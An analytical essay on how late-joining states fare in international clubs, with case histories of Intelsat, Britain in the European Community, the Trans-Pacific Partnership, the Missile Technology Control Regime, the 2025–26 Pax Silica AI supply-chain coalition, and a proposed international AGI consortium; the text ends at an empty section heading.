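Every member of the European Union can veto its most important decisions, so a newcomer would gain no special advantage from having a veto but would be seriously handicapped without one. In June 2026, Germany, France and three other founding members proposed restrictions that would temporarily deny new members that veto. The other members could then agree on a budget without offering the newcomers anything.

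A newcomer's vote can also weaken an existing member. Suppose three members have 3, 2 and 2 votes and a decision needs 5. The largest member can block any decision, because the other two have only 4 votes between them. If a fourth member joins with one vote and the threshold stays at 5, the three smaller members can pass a decision without the largest. In experiments that enlarged committees, average earnings moved in the direction such calculations imply. Founders who foresee this can raise the threshold before they admit anyone.

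### Blocs, broken promises and earlier losses

Responders in the ultimatum game face the proposer alone. When weak players can combine, they often do. *Strength Is Still a Weakness in Coalition Formation*, a set of experiments published in 2021, let groups of three landowners of unequal strength form coalitions. In one experiment, the strongest landowner joined only 15 per cent of the coalitions that formed, because the weaker two expected it to demand too much and made offers to each other instead. They could share a payoff without the strongest landowner, but states outside a club can't do the same if the founders control what those states want.

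An accepted split is also final in the laboratory, while a government can accept a term and later reopen it or do the minimum to comply. China's delegation did the minimum in the WTO's yearly reviews. A government that expects to get away with either tactic loses less by accepting, so this difference may make the experiments overstate how often states would refuse.

None of these games has a network effect. *Decision Maker Preferences for International Legal Cooperation*, by Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and colleagues, comes closest. It combined behavioural experiments with a survey about trade treaties and found that more patient people were more likely to prefer treaties with many members, which is different from feeling forced to join a treaty because everyone else has signed.

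The players also start with nothing, so refusing only leaves them where they began. In Gruber's theory, an outsider has already lost something by the time it receives an offer, and refusing won't bring it back. People in that position might refuse more often out of resentment, or less often because they can't bear a further loss. Testing this would require an experiment in which some players form a club that harms the others and then offer them membership.

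## Whether late members changed the rules: four case histories

A state that joins a club can spend decades trying to improve its terms. China has not changed its terms at the WTO, but some other late members did better. The satellite consortium Intelsat, the European Community, the Trans-Pacific Partnership and the Missile Technology Control Regime all had rules before certain members joined. Their histories show what those members gave up to get in, what they changed later and where they got the power to do it.

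### Intelsat

Intelsat built and ran the first worldwide system of communications satellites. The United States had a long lead in the technology, and in 1964 it negotiated interim agreements with western European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Each member's quota determined its share of the costs and ownership and its votes on the governing committee. Comsat, a private company set up under a 1962 US law, held the US quota and managed the system.

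The treaty text in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists 19 founding investors. Other states could join, but their original quotas could not add up to more than 17 per cent, and every existing quota shrank in proportion to make room for them. In per cent, the quotas were:

| Members | At the start | If latecomers took the full 17% |
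|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 | 50.6 |
| 15 European states | 30.5 | 25.3 |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| Latecomers | 0 | 17.0 |

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) gives the United States a starting share of 60.1 per cent and a guaranteed minimum of 50.5 per cent. These figures are inconsistent, because reducing 60.1 by 17 per cent gives 49.9, which is not a majority. The treaty's starting figure is 61.0 per cent, and the same reduction brings it to 50.6.

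The committee decided ordinary matters by a majority of votes, so the United States could pass them alone once enough members were present. For fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets, the choice of satellites and the financial terms for new members, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's votes by at least 12.5, which at the start meant 73.5 votes. The other members had only 39 votes between them, so none of these decisions could pass without the United States. But Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5 votes, so the United States also needed some European support. If the committee was still deadlocked after 60 days, the required margin fell to 8.5 for some decisions, which the United States could then pass with the support of those three countries alone.

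Latecomers with the full 17 votes could have given the United States the margin it needed without Europe's help. They could not have outvoted the United States, though, because all the other members together would have had 49.4 votes.

A state that joined Intelsat late helped pay for satellites whose manager it had not chosen, on financial terms that the United States could veto. The other terms were mild. Any member of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, could join, and all Intelsat members could use inventions from Intelsat's contracts royalty-free for the satellite system.

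The founders had also promised to renegotiate. The committee had to report on permanent arrangements by January 1969, and the United States then had three months to call a conference. The new arrangements had to give every member a chance to help determine general policy. According to Forethought, the United States made this promise to get a quick agreement on favourable terms, and everyone expected Europe to be in a stronger position later. But nobody promised a particular result, and the interim agreements were to stay in force until the members replaced them, so the United States would keep its majority if the talks failed.

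When the conference opened in February 1969, Intelsat had 69 members, at least 50 of them latecomers. *INTELSAT Conference Issues* sets out the American position that a new assembly of members should have only a low-key role and that Comsat should remain manager, at least for the time being. Algeria, India, Mexico and Nigeria, none of them founding investors, were in the working group that suggested an agenda on Intelsat's structure, according to the conference's *Statements of Committee I of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969).

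The talks took 27 months, and a compromise from Japan and Australia broke the main deadlock in 1970. The resulting treaty, published in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), took effect on 12 February 1973. It set no limit on the latecomers' combined share. Each member's investment share now depended on its use of the satellites, and no member of the new board of governors could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes.

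A substantive decision needed the support of at least four governors with two thirds of the votes, or of all but three governors. A United States with 40 per cent of the votes could block the two-thirds route by itself. But on a board of 25, any 22 governors could overrule it, however few votes they had, so it needed three allies to be sure of blocking a decision.

The treaty also created an assembly in which each state had one vote. The assembly could decide on amendments, but most of its other powers were advisory. Small members gained more from a rule that let groups of five or more from the same region share a seat on the board, however little they had invested. Up to five such seats were allowed. Comsat lost management of the system after a transition that lasted until 1979. Members could set up regional satellite systems after consulting Intelsat, whose findings were only recommendations.

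Abbott Washburn, who chaired the American delegation in the later part of the talks, said in the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985) that Comsat's managers expected their share to fall anyway. They could see that membership was growing fast and that other countries' use of the satellites would grow faster than America's. Washburn was describing his own deal 14 years later and had reason to make it sound sensible. But he also recalled that Comsat's chairman, James McCormack, had seemed to take the outcome as a personal defeat, so not everyone at the company thought it inevitable.

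The United States also needed other countries to make the system work. It wanted worldwide coverage partly to gain influence in developing countries, and those countries had to build ground stations or let others build them. The permanent agreement could take effect only if two thirds of the members accepted it. The latecomers could have stopped it by refusing to sign, but that would have left them with the interim terms they disliked.

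It is less clear how much the prospect of a rival system contributed. In the early 1960s European governments had considered threatening to build one but realised that they lacked the technology. By 1971 France and West Germany were developing their own satellites, called Symphonie, but they needed American rockets to launch them, and the United States agreed only on condition that the satellites would not compete commercially with Intelsat. Lipscy argues in *Renegotiating the World Order* that international institutions change more readily when they face more competition, and uses Intelsat as one of his cases. His argument fits Intelsat's privatisation in 2001 well, since Intelsat was by then competing with regional satellites and fibre-optic cables, but it fits the 1971 agreement less well because Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for years afterwards.

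European founding members also pushed for change. They had secured the promise of new talks in 1964 and led the campaign for regional systems. Latecomers gained a great deal from the new treaty, but they might have gained much less without the support of discontented founders.

### Britain in the European Community

Britain took part in the early talks on a European common market in 1955 but withdrew, and six other countries founded the European Economic Community. France vetoed British membership in 1963 and 1967. Entry talks opened on 30 June 1970, and Britain joined on 1 January 1973, with Ireland and Denmark.

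The six members settled two important policies just before the talks. In April 1970 they agreed to finance the Community from customs duties, levies on imported food and a share of value added tax (VAT), up to 1 per cent of the value of the goods and services taxed. Most of the money went to farmers. Britain imported a lot of food from outside the Community and had a small farm sector, so it could expect to pay in much more than it got back.

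The six reached their other agreement on the day the talks opened. It gave fishing boats from every member equal access to all members' waters. The four applicants (Britain, Ireland, Denmark and Norway) had much richer fishing grounds than the six.

Britain accepted both policies and got some time to adjust. Its budget payments rose in stages until the late 1970s. Until the end of 1982, it could reserve most waters within six miles of its coast, and some out to twelve, for boats that traditionally fished there. The Community also gave a vague assurance that it would find a fair solution if the budget ever produced an unacceptable situation. Norway negotiated terms too, but its voters rejected them, and fishing was one of the main reasons.

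The British government renegotiated its terms in 1974 and 1975 and won a mechanism for correcting excessive payments, which brought it little or nothing. Margaret Thatcher, prime minister from 1979, obtained temporary refunds. In May 1982 Britain tried to block the yearly rise in farm prices to increase the pressure. It relied on a custom that members would not outvote a government that claimed a vital national interest, but the others voted the increase through.

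Two years later Britain had a veto that nobody could ignore. Farm spending had brought the Community up against its VAT ceiling, and the members also wanted money for the entry of Spain and Portugal. Raising the ceiling needed the agreement of every government and ratification in every member state. At Fontainebleau in June 1984, Britain agreed to a ceiling of 1.4 per cent, and the others agreed to a permanent British rebate. In simplified form, it was:

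rebate = 0.66 × (Britain's share of VAT payments − Britain's share of spending) × total spending in member states

If Britain supplied 20 per cent of the VAT money and received 12 per cent of a total of 30 billion, the gap would be 2.4 billion and the rebate about 1.6 billion. The other members paid for the rebate, with Germany paying a reduced share. Ending the rebate also required unanimity, so Britain could now use its veto to protect it. Britain gave up part of the rebate in 2005, after ten poorer countries joined the Union, and kept the rest until it left.

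The rebate greatly reduced what Britain paid but left the rules it had objected to largely in place. The Community went on raising money in much the same way and spending most of it on farms.

Britain had much less success with fishing, although it had the same government and the same votes. If the members had failed to agree on a new policy by the end of 1982, the coastal limits would have expired and boats from other members could have claimed the right to fish up to British beaches, so delay threatened Britain more than most of the others. The agreement of January 1983 kept the coastal zones for another ten years, and the members have renewed them since. It divided the catch mainly by what each country had caught in the past, with some allowance for fishing that Britain had lost in distant waters. Equal access remained the rule beyond the coastal zones.

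### The Trans-Pacific Partnership

The most influential late entrant to the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP) was the United States. New Zealand, Chile, Singapore and Brunei had started with their own agreement in 2005, as PCB's *Canada And Mexico Accept Invitations For The Trans-Pacific Partnership* reports. When the United States became interested in 2008, the four opened talks on a new and much larger agreement instead of asking it to sign the existing text. American negotiators wrote or shaped many of the new rules. The four small founders cared far more about access to the American market than about keeping their text.

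Canada and Mexico were received differently. The nine countries then in the talks invited Mexico on 18 June 2012, according to USTR's *U.S. Trade Representative Kirk Welcomes Mexico* (2012), and Canada at about the same time. WTO Center Vietnam's *Trans-Pacific Partnership expands* reported that both would have to accept everything the nine had already agreed, unless the nine chose to reopen it. IP-Watch's *Canada, Mexico Tilt Weight West In Complex Trans-Pacific Partnership Talks* (2012) reported that Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, had asked whether Canada would have second-class status and have to take or leave the existing text. *Canada and Mexico Join the Trans-Pacific Partnership Agreement Talks*, from the anti-smoking campaign group ASH, said that the two had agreed to this condition without being allowed to see the text.

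Canada formally joined on 9 October 2012, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada Formally Joins Trans-Pacific Partnership* (2012). The nine had held two more rounds of talks since the invitation.

The condition was probably less harsh than it sounds, because the nine had finished very little of the agreement by the summer of 2012 and the talks went on for another three years. In those talks, Canada won an annex that let it keep its own system for dealing with online copyright infringement. But the condition gave the nine a reason to close chapters before the newcomers arrived, much as the European Community had done with fishing.

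Twelve countries signed the TPP in February 2016, and the United States withdrew the following January. Under the treaty's rules, it could now take effect only if at least six signatories with 85 per cent of the group's combined output ratified it, which was impossible without the United States. The other eleven therefore needed a new treaty, which gave them a chance to change the text.

They used it sparingly, suspending 20 provisions in the list they published in November 2017 and 22 in the final text. Many concerned intellectual property, including longer copyright terms, protection for the test data behind new medicines, and the range of inventions members had to make patentable, according to IP-Watch's *TPP Texts Show Suspended IP Provisions* (2017). The United States had been the main advocate of these rules. Global Affairs Canada's *Annex II* shows that the eleven also suspended rules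 that would have let foreign investors take contract disputes with governments to international arbitration.

Canada had some influence on the outcome. Its prime minister stayed away from a meeting in November 2017 where leaders were supposed to announce the deal, and the delay helped Canada secure further changes. But the founders and the earlier entrants wanted changes too, so Canada's late arrival in the talks does little to explain why the provisions were dropped.

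The rest of the text and all the promises on market access stayed the same. Asian Trade Centre's *From 11 to 12 Again?* notes that many of the eleven would have liked to change more, and describes the promises they kept as painful concessions to the United States. They had made those concessions to gain access to the American market and now kept them without getting it, partly because they hoped the United States would return and partly because reopening one promise would have encouraged everyone to reopen others.

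According to *CPTPP suspensions explained*, from Australia's foreign ministry, the eleven suspended the American-backed provisions instead of deleting them, and can restore them only by consensus. If the United States applied to rejoin, any one member could therefore keep them suspended.

The new treaty, the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), took effect in December 2018. Applicants negotiate their terms of accession with the members (Canada Gazette, *Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership*, 2020). Britain applied in February 2021. The members expected it to comply with all the existing rules and offer a high standard of market access, so it negotiated its own tariffs and exceptions, not the common text. The parties signed the *Accession protocol of the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (UK Government,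 2023) in July 2023.

Among other changes, Britain agreed to remove its tariffs on Malaysian palm oil and amended its laws on public procurement and performers' rights. It kept its ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, although Canada wanted it to accept such beef. Membership began in December 2024, but it did not yet apply between Britain and either Canada or Mexico, which had not ratified Britain's entry.

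Britain now helps decide on the next applicants, who face the same conditions. Costa Rica began talks in late 2024, and in November 2025 the members agreed to open talks with Uruguay. They also named the United Arab Emirates, the Philippines, Indonesia and Cambodia as candidates for talks in 2026. China and Taiwan applied within a week of each other in September 2021, but by the end of 2025 the members had not opened talks with either.

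### The Missile Technology Control Regime

The United States, Canada, Japan, Britain, France, Italy and West Germany announced the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987. It is an informal arrangement, not a treaty, in which members agree to restrict exports of missiles and related technology, with the tightest limits on systems that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. The guidelines do not require members to give up their own missiles, and the United States, Britain and France kept theirs.

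States that joined the Missile Technology Control Regime late often had to do more than its founders. Members admit new states by consensus, and from 1993 the United States would support an applicant only if it gave up offensive missiles able to carry a 500-kilogram payload at least 300 kilometres. The United States exempted the states that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, and later made further exceptions.

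| Entrant | Year | Missiles and rockets |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 1993 | Ended its Condor II missile programme |
| South Africa | 1995 | Ended its long-range missile and space rocket programmes |
| Brazil | 1995 | Renounced long-range military missiles but kept its space rocket programme |
| Russia | 1995 | Kept its missiles as a recognised nuclear power |
| Ukraine | 1998 | Kept its Scud missiles |
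| South Korea | 2001 | Could build missiles with a range of up to 300 kilometres |
| India | 2016 | Kept all its missiles, some with ranges of about 5,000 kilometres |

The states that won exceptions had something the United States wanted. Ukraine had inherited a large Soviet missile industry, so its export controls mattered. It also agreed in 1998 not to supply turbines for a nuclear power station in Iran. The United States saw India as a partner against China and wanted India to follow the export rules.

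India's alternative to joining had also improved. In 1992 the United States imposed sanctions on India's space agency for buying rocket engine technology from Russia, but India eventually developed such an engine itself. By 2016 membership offered too little to justify giving up its missiles. India therefore met both conditions that ease the terms of entry in the bargaining model. Even so, Italy reportedly held up its admission in 2015 over a dispute about two Italian marines whom India had charged with killing fishermen.

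Late members have not rewritten the regime's main rules, though any of them can block a change. The United States tried for several years to get consensus to relax the limits on exports of large drones. When it failed, it announced in July 2020 that it would interpret the rules more loosely for slower drones. Because the regime is informal, the other members could veto a change to its text but could not stop a powerful founder from interpreting it differently.

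South Korea renegotiated its missile restrictions with the United States several times from 2012, as North Korea's missiles improved, and the two governments abolished them in 2021. The restrictions came from an understanding between two allies, so South Korea, unlike China at the WTO, had to persuade only one government.

### Where the power came from

| Late entrants | Terms already fixed | What changed later | Main source of power |
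|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat's latecomers | American majority, 17% limit on their quotas | A much fairer voting system | Promised renegotiation |
| Britain in the Community | Budget and fishing rules | Its own payments, and fishing slightly | Veto over new revenue |
| Canada and Mexico in the TPP | Text already agreed | Some rules the United States had wanted | American departure |
| Entrants to the missile regime | Export rules, and often an American demand to disarm | No main rule, though South Korea's limits ended | American interest in the entrant |

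These cases are more useful for testing explanations, since four chosen cases can't show how often late members change the rules. Intelsat and the British rebate are well known largely because something changed, and many late members that tried and failed have left less of a record. Even if these four clubs were a random sample and three counted as successes, the true rate could be anywhere from about 19 to 99 per cent.

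A veto was neither necessary nor sufficient for late members to change the rules. Intelsat's latecomers gained the most without a veto on the governing committee, while members of the missile regime have a veto and have changed little. Britain's experience suggests that a veto works when the other members want something the holder can block. Britain could block many decisions from 1973, but it won the rebate only when the Community was running out of money and the others could not raise more without British consent. Hungary was in a similar position when the European Union wanted to send aid to Ukraine.

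Intelsat's members and the Community had both promised to renegotiate their rules by a deadline, which gave latecomers a date and a forum for seeking changes. In both cases failed talks would have favoured the other side, since the American majority in Intelsat would have survived and Britain's coastal protection would have lapsed without a new fishing agreement. Yet Intelsat's latecomers did much better than British fishermen. This may be because the United States wanted nearly every country to use its satellites, while the Community's other members already had access to British waters and only had to keep it.

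The evidence is mixed on whether rival options helped late members change the rules. India's own missile programme helped it join on good terms but did not affect the rules afterwards. Europe's plans for its own satellites probably helped it in the Intelsat talks, though they gave it little leverage while it depended on American rockets. Britain could threaten to leave the Community, but the threat was less credible after its voters chose by two to one in 1975 to stay.

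The TPP is the only one of the four cases in which the leading member left, and the remaining members changed less than they could have. They removed rules that the United States had wanted and most of the others had not, but kept nearly everything else. The opportunity to make changes lasted only from January 2017, when the United States withdrew, to March 2018, when the remaining eleven signed the new treaty. By the time Britain applied three years later, the members were again treating the text as fixed.

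## Late joiners in the US-led coalition on AI supply chains

Governments have also begun to form clubs around AI. The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the chips, minerals and energy that AI needs. It is relevant here because governments have joined at different times and many want better access to American technology, although Pax Silica does not develop AGI and has no monopoly on AI or chips.

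The founding text, the Pax Silica Declaration, is about 500 words long. Its signatories intend to reduce "excessive dependencies", cooperate on screening foreign investment and protect sensitive technologies. They also say they will try to give "trusted partners" access to the whole range of AI technology, but the declaration does not define the term. It has no admission procedure, voting rule or penalty. Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information describes the declaration as non-binding in its *MDDI Statement on Singapore’s Participation at the Pax Silica Summit* (2025). Reporters asked Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who designed the initiative, what signatories would have to do. He mentioned sharing information but gave few other details, according to Science|Business.

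### Who signed, and when

Seven governments signed the Pax Silica Declaration on 12 December 2025, according to *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025). *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the ten governments that signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration, in November 2026.

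| Joined Pax Silica | New signatories | Total | Signed in San Francisco? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2025 | Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States | 7 | All |
| January 2026 | Qatar, United Arab Emirates | 9 | Both |
| 20 February | India | 10 | Yes |
| 17 March | Sweden | 11 | No |
| April | Finland, Philippines | 13 | Neither |
| 6 May | Norway | 14 | No |
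| Late June | European Union, Germany, Greece, Netherlands, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan, Panama and one other | 24 | None |
| 31 July | Italy | 25 | No |

Press counts of the June entrants differ. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reported nine, while MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reported ten. Ten fits the other totals better. Verfassungsblog (2026) counted 24 signatories after the June summit, and ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) counted 25 by August, after Italy had signed. Some lists include all three of El Salvador, Paraguay and Portugal, which would make 27, so probably only one of them had signed the declaration itself. Greece's accession date is also uncertain. Euronews' *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'*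 (2026) listed it as a member on 1 June, but the State Department announced its accession later that month, along with those of the European Union and Germany.

Part of the confusion about membership comes from governments that support the initiative but have not signed the declaration. Taiwan endorsed the declaration's principles in a separate joint statement, according to Startmag's *All about Pax Silica*. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* includes Taiwan in the grouping anyway. Canada took part in related discussions in December 2025 but has not signed.

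At the June summit, 35 governments signed a different document, the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, according to *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second "Pax Silica Summit"* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Signing it did not make a government a member of Pax Silica. MLex describes the statement as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI.

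### What the later entrants signed

The declaration seems to have changed more before the founders signed it than it has since. In December 2025 NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* printed a harsher version. It opened by recalling President Trump's call for a new era of economic diplomacy, which the signed text leaves out. Other passages differ too:

| NE Global's version | Signed version |
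|---|---|
| "coercive dependencies" | "excessive dependencies" |
| "state-backed overcapacity" | "overcapacity" |
| Coordinate enforcement to keep out "countries or entities of concern" | Cooperate on enforcement, with no target named |
| Build "only trusted information networks" | Build "trusted information networks" |

NE Global's version also contains the garbled phrase "countries with countries or entities of concern", so it was probably an unfinished draft. If so, someone later removed nearly every phrase that alluded to China. Most of the other founders trade heavily with China, which gave them a clear motive to ask for the cuts, but American officials could also have made the cuts on their own.

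Later entrants appear to have signed essentially the same text as the founders. The copy of the *Pax Silica Declaration* that the Lithuanian government has since posted differs from the Australian copy only in that signatories intend to work on "enhancing" investment security instead of "cooperating on" it. Lithuania is not on the usual lists of members, so its copy is only indirect evidence of what later entrants signed.

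A latecomer to Pax Silica therefore had to accept a text it had not written, but so far that text has required very little of members. This is almost the opposite of WTO accession, where applicants must accept the common rules and then further terms. The United States has also invited countries to join, including Bangladesh in August 2026. This fits the bargaining model, since an American government that wants a broad coalition against dependence on China has good reason to ask little of new members.

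### Three months of argument in the European Union

The European Union's entry took longer than most. On 27 March 2026 the member states' representatives failed to authorise the European Commission to negotiate with Washington. Paulic reported in *Semiconductors* that France would have voted against authorisation and feared American-centred governance and an initiative that mainly served American economic interests. France denied that it was alone, telling Agence Europe that seven other members also wanted clarification and objected to an American refusal to negotiate (*‘Pax Silica’ and semi-conductors*, 2026).

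Meanwhile, EU members were joining individually. Sweden had signed ten days before the failed decision, and Finland signed in April. According to The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica, the US-led chip pact*, the Commission wanted governments to join as a bloc, and some governments feared that the United States would try to divide them. Although the EU's members already belonged to a powerful club, they could not stop each other from making the separate deals that undermine a bloc of outsiders.

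The Commission eventually satisfied the doubters with a statement to the Council, which is described in Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission to have EU join*. The Commission promised to seek the Council's guidance before meetings and on any change to the initiative, and stated that joining would not affect the EU's regulatory autonomy or its rules on export controls and foreign investment.

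The ambassadors approved the plan on 3 June without discussion, Agence Europe reported (*Member States approve EU participation in US ‘Pax silica’ initiative*, 2026). A senior official travelled to the United States on 23 June to sign for the EU, a Commission spokesperson told Adnkronos (*EU, ‘Pax Silica signed, senior official at summit today’*, 2026).

The Commission gave most of these assurances to EU member states, so they do not bind the United States. Washington did answer questions about governance, and it explicitly promised that Pax Silica would complement the G7's work, not replace it. The EU had less assurance about access to advanced chips, which mattered most commercially. The Commission assumed that a joint statement of August 2025 already guaranteed this access, but it still intended to ask the United States to confirm that there would be no export restrictions.

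The two sides also describe the declaration differently. In December 2025 Helberg said, in remarks quoted by Asia Times, that it "commits us to a process" for aligning export controls and foreign investment screening. The Commission holds that its export controls are unaffected. The text allows both readings because it mentions only cooperation on enforcing "our respective policies". This vagueness made the declaration easier to sign but postponed the disagreement.

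Europeans disagree about how much influence joining gives them. Supporters argue that Europe makes too few advanced chips to manage alone, so it should help shape the rules from inside. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) also promised new opportunities for European business. Critics think Europe has tied itself to an American system of technology and export controls in return for a seat at meetings that the United States runs. France called the initiative an attempt to colonise Europe. Verfassungsblog accepts that the EU did not join naively but objects to how little public scrutiny the decision received.

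A seat gives little formal power, as critics say, because members have nothing to vote on and Helberg chaired the June summit. France's main fear is a loss of control over European policy, but the declaration does not contain the obligations that this would require.

### Bilateral demands and benefits

India was missing from the first Pax Silica summit, for which the opposition Congress party criticised Prime Minister Narendra Modi's government, but it joined ten weeks later. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that some commentators saw the initiative as a "club" whose insiders could enforce chokepoints in the supply of chips. On that view, India had to join to avoid being cut off, which is close to Gruber's account of why states join clubs they did not ask for. But according to Carnegie, the State Department had always presented the initiative as being about AI more than chips. Ten weeks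 is also too short a time to tell whether exclusion harmed India.

Sweden's foreign minister, Maria Malmer Stenergard, said cooperation would improve the country's competitiveness and technical expertise, according to the Government of Sweden's *Sweden joins Pax Silica initiative* (2026).

Bilateral projects seem to bring both the more valuable benefits and the more serious demands. In June, Helberg pointed to close US work with the United Arab Emirates on an AI partnership (The National, 2026).

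The Philippines signed the declaration on 17 April and announced plans with the United States for a 4,000-acre industrial zone. In May Joshua Bingcang, the head of the Philippine agency responsible for the site, said the United States had asked for American law to apply in the zone and for diplomatic immunity for American personnel. The Philippine government refused. Helberg denied seeking immunity and said the aim was legal certainty for investors.

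If Bingcang's account is correct, the United States made a request of the Philippines after it joined that was far more intrusive than anything in the declaration. But the Philippines could refuse and remain a member, so the request was not a condition of entry. The zone has also become a domestic political problem. Tens of thousands of people protested against it in November, according to *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026).

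### The ten signatories in San Francisco

The San Francisco Declaration may matter more to late entrants than the original text. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reports that the declaration sets up five working groups to coordinate the protection of strategic technologies and critical infrastructure, but imposes no immediate trade restrictions. The signatories agreed to treat AI supply chain security as a shared task, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026).

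Its ten signatories are exactly the ten governments that had joined Pax Silica by 20 February. None of the 15 that joined later, including the European Union and Germany, signed it. This looks like more than a coincidence, but it has several possible explanations. The United States may have chosen only governments it trusted, or it may have offered the text to everyone and found that only these ten were ready. The EU had needed three months to agree to a vaguer declaration, and at least seven of the later entrants are EU members or the EU itself.

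It is also unclear who drafted the San Francisco Declaration or whether the other members will be asked to sign it. The United States leads the initiative and probably wrote the first draft. The reference to Trump in NE Global's version suggests that it also did so in 2025. India missed the founding of Pax Silica but was present when the working groups started, so it may have more say over their rules than Germany does. The group of ten would fit the strategy of starting small that Downs and colleagues described, though this may not be deliberate.

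*San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accused the signatories of building an "exclusive small circle" and blockading the AI supply chain in the name of security.

### China's alternative

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai in July 2025. It has begun to attract members, reportedly including Singapore, which helped found Pax Silica, and Kazakhstan, which joined Pax Silica in June 2026. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes China's ambition to build alternative institutions for AI governance.

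WAICO gives governments another forum, but it is not yet a close substitute for Pax Silica. A country that wants American chips can't get them from a Chinese-led organisation, though it might get Chinese technology or a larger voice in discussions of AI rules. Singapore and Kazakhstan suggest that governments don't yet have to choose between the two. That could change, because the United States was reportedly preparing in August to tell its partners that they must pick a side in the AI race with China. If it insists, governments that belong to both would have to leave WAICO to stay in Pax Silica.

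### How much a cheap signature reveals

Pax Silica grew from seven signatories to 25 in less than eight months. That speed isn't evidence of how much states feared being left out, although the growth resembles the cascade in Baldwin's domino theory. If membership requires almost nothing of a state, even a tiny disadvantage from exclusion is enough to make it join, and so is a minor benefit such as being photographed with American officials.

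The French case is more informative, because France did see a downside and eventually gave way. But the Commission gave its assurances at about the same time as other members departed from the common position, so it is hard to say which mattered more. Sceptics initially saw the declaration as a "largely symbolic gesture", in the words of one analyst quoted by Science|Business, and they have not clearly been proved wrong. The declaration's largest financial proposal is a $250 million fund, and Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) raises questions about how the United States will finance and monitor the fund and a $50 million cargo-verification project in Panama.

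The working groups could provide a better test. If the ten agree on common export controls and then invite the European Union to accept them unchanged, the EU will face roughly the choice that Canada and Mexico faced in the Trans-Pacific Partnership. The EU would have some leverage, since ASML, which makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, is based in the Netherlands, a member state.

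## What a proposed AGI consortium would offer late members

Pax Silica requires little more than a signature from its members. A consortium with a monopoly on AGI would require much more. The most detailed draft plan for one is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which calls its proposal "Intelsat for AGI", after the satellite consortium. The research note is a work in progress and says that many of its specifics are probably wrong. It includes a draft treaty in plain English, which we can read as an offer to states that join late.

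The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join, although Taiwan makes the most advanced chips. Taiwan and China could each join later, as could any other government and any company worth more than $1 trillion.

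### What members and outsiders get

| | Founding members | Later members | Outsiders in good standing | Other outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must limit their own AI training | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can buy access to the project's open models | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can buy frontier chips | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Share of profits | By investment | By investment | From a reserve | None |
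| Share of equity | 67% | Up to 23% | 10% | None |
| Can shut down the data centres | Yes | No | No | No |

A later member would have to contribute money, goods or services. It would also need the project's approval to train any AI model using more than 10^27 FLOP (arithmetic operations), and inspectors would check that the model could not do much to automate AI research. The limit is fairly generous at first. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so a member could use roughly 250 times as much without approval. But the project could change the limit, so a state that accepts it can't know how strict it will become.

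Founding members would accept the same limit outside the project. A latecomer would have the same obligations as a founder but fewer rights, whereas China has more obligations than other WTO members but the same formal say. Only founders would have access to the data centres' kill switches. They would also hold encrypted parts of the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and two thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights.

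A state that stays outside would keep its good standing only if it verifiably has not trained models above the limit without permission and has not carried out cyber attacks or "other aggressive action" against members. In return, it could trade in AI products, and members would promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. But it would have no right to buy chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022. Many countries can buy such chips today, so even a cooperative outsider could lose something it now has, which is the kind of loss Gruber's theory describes.

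States that lose their good standing would lose all AI-related trade. That penalty might be modest today, but if AGI can do nearly all economically useful work, almost every product will eventually be AI-related, and the penalty will be close to a full embargo.

The reserve for countries in good standing favours small ones, because half of it goes to countries in equal shares and only half in proportion to population. If the project made a profit of $1 trillion a year and 190 countries qualified, each would get about $260 million plus $6 per inhabitant. A state of 100,000 people would receive about $2,600 per head, compared with about $6 for a state of a billion.

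### Who could outvote whom

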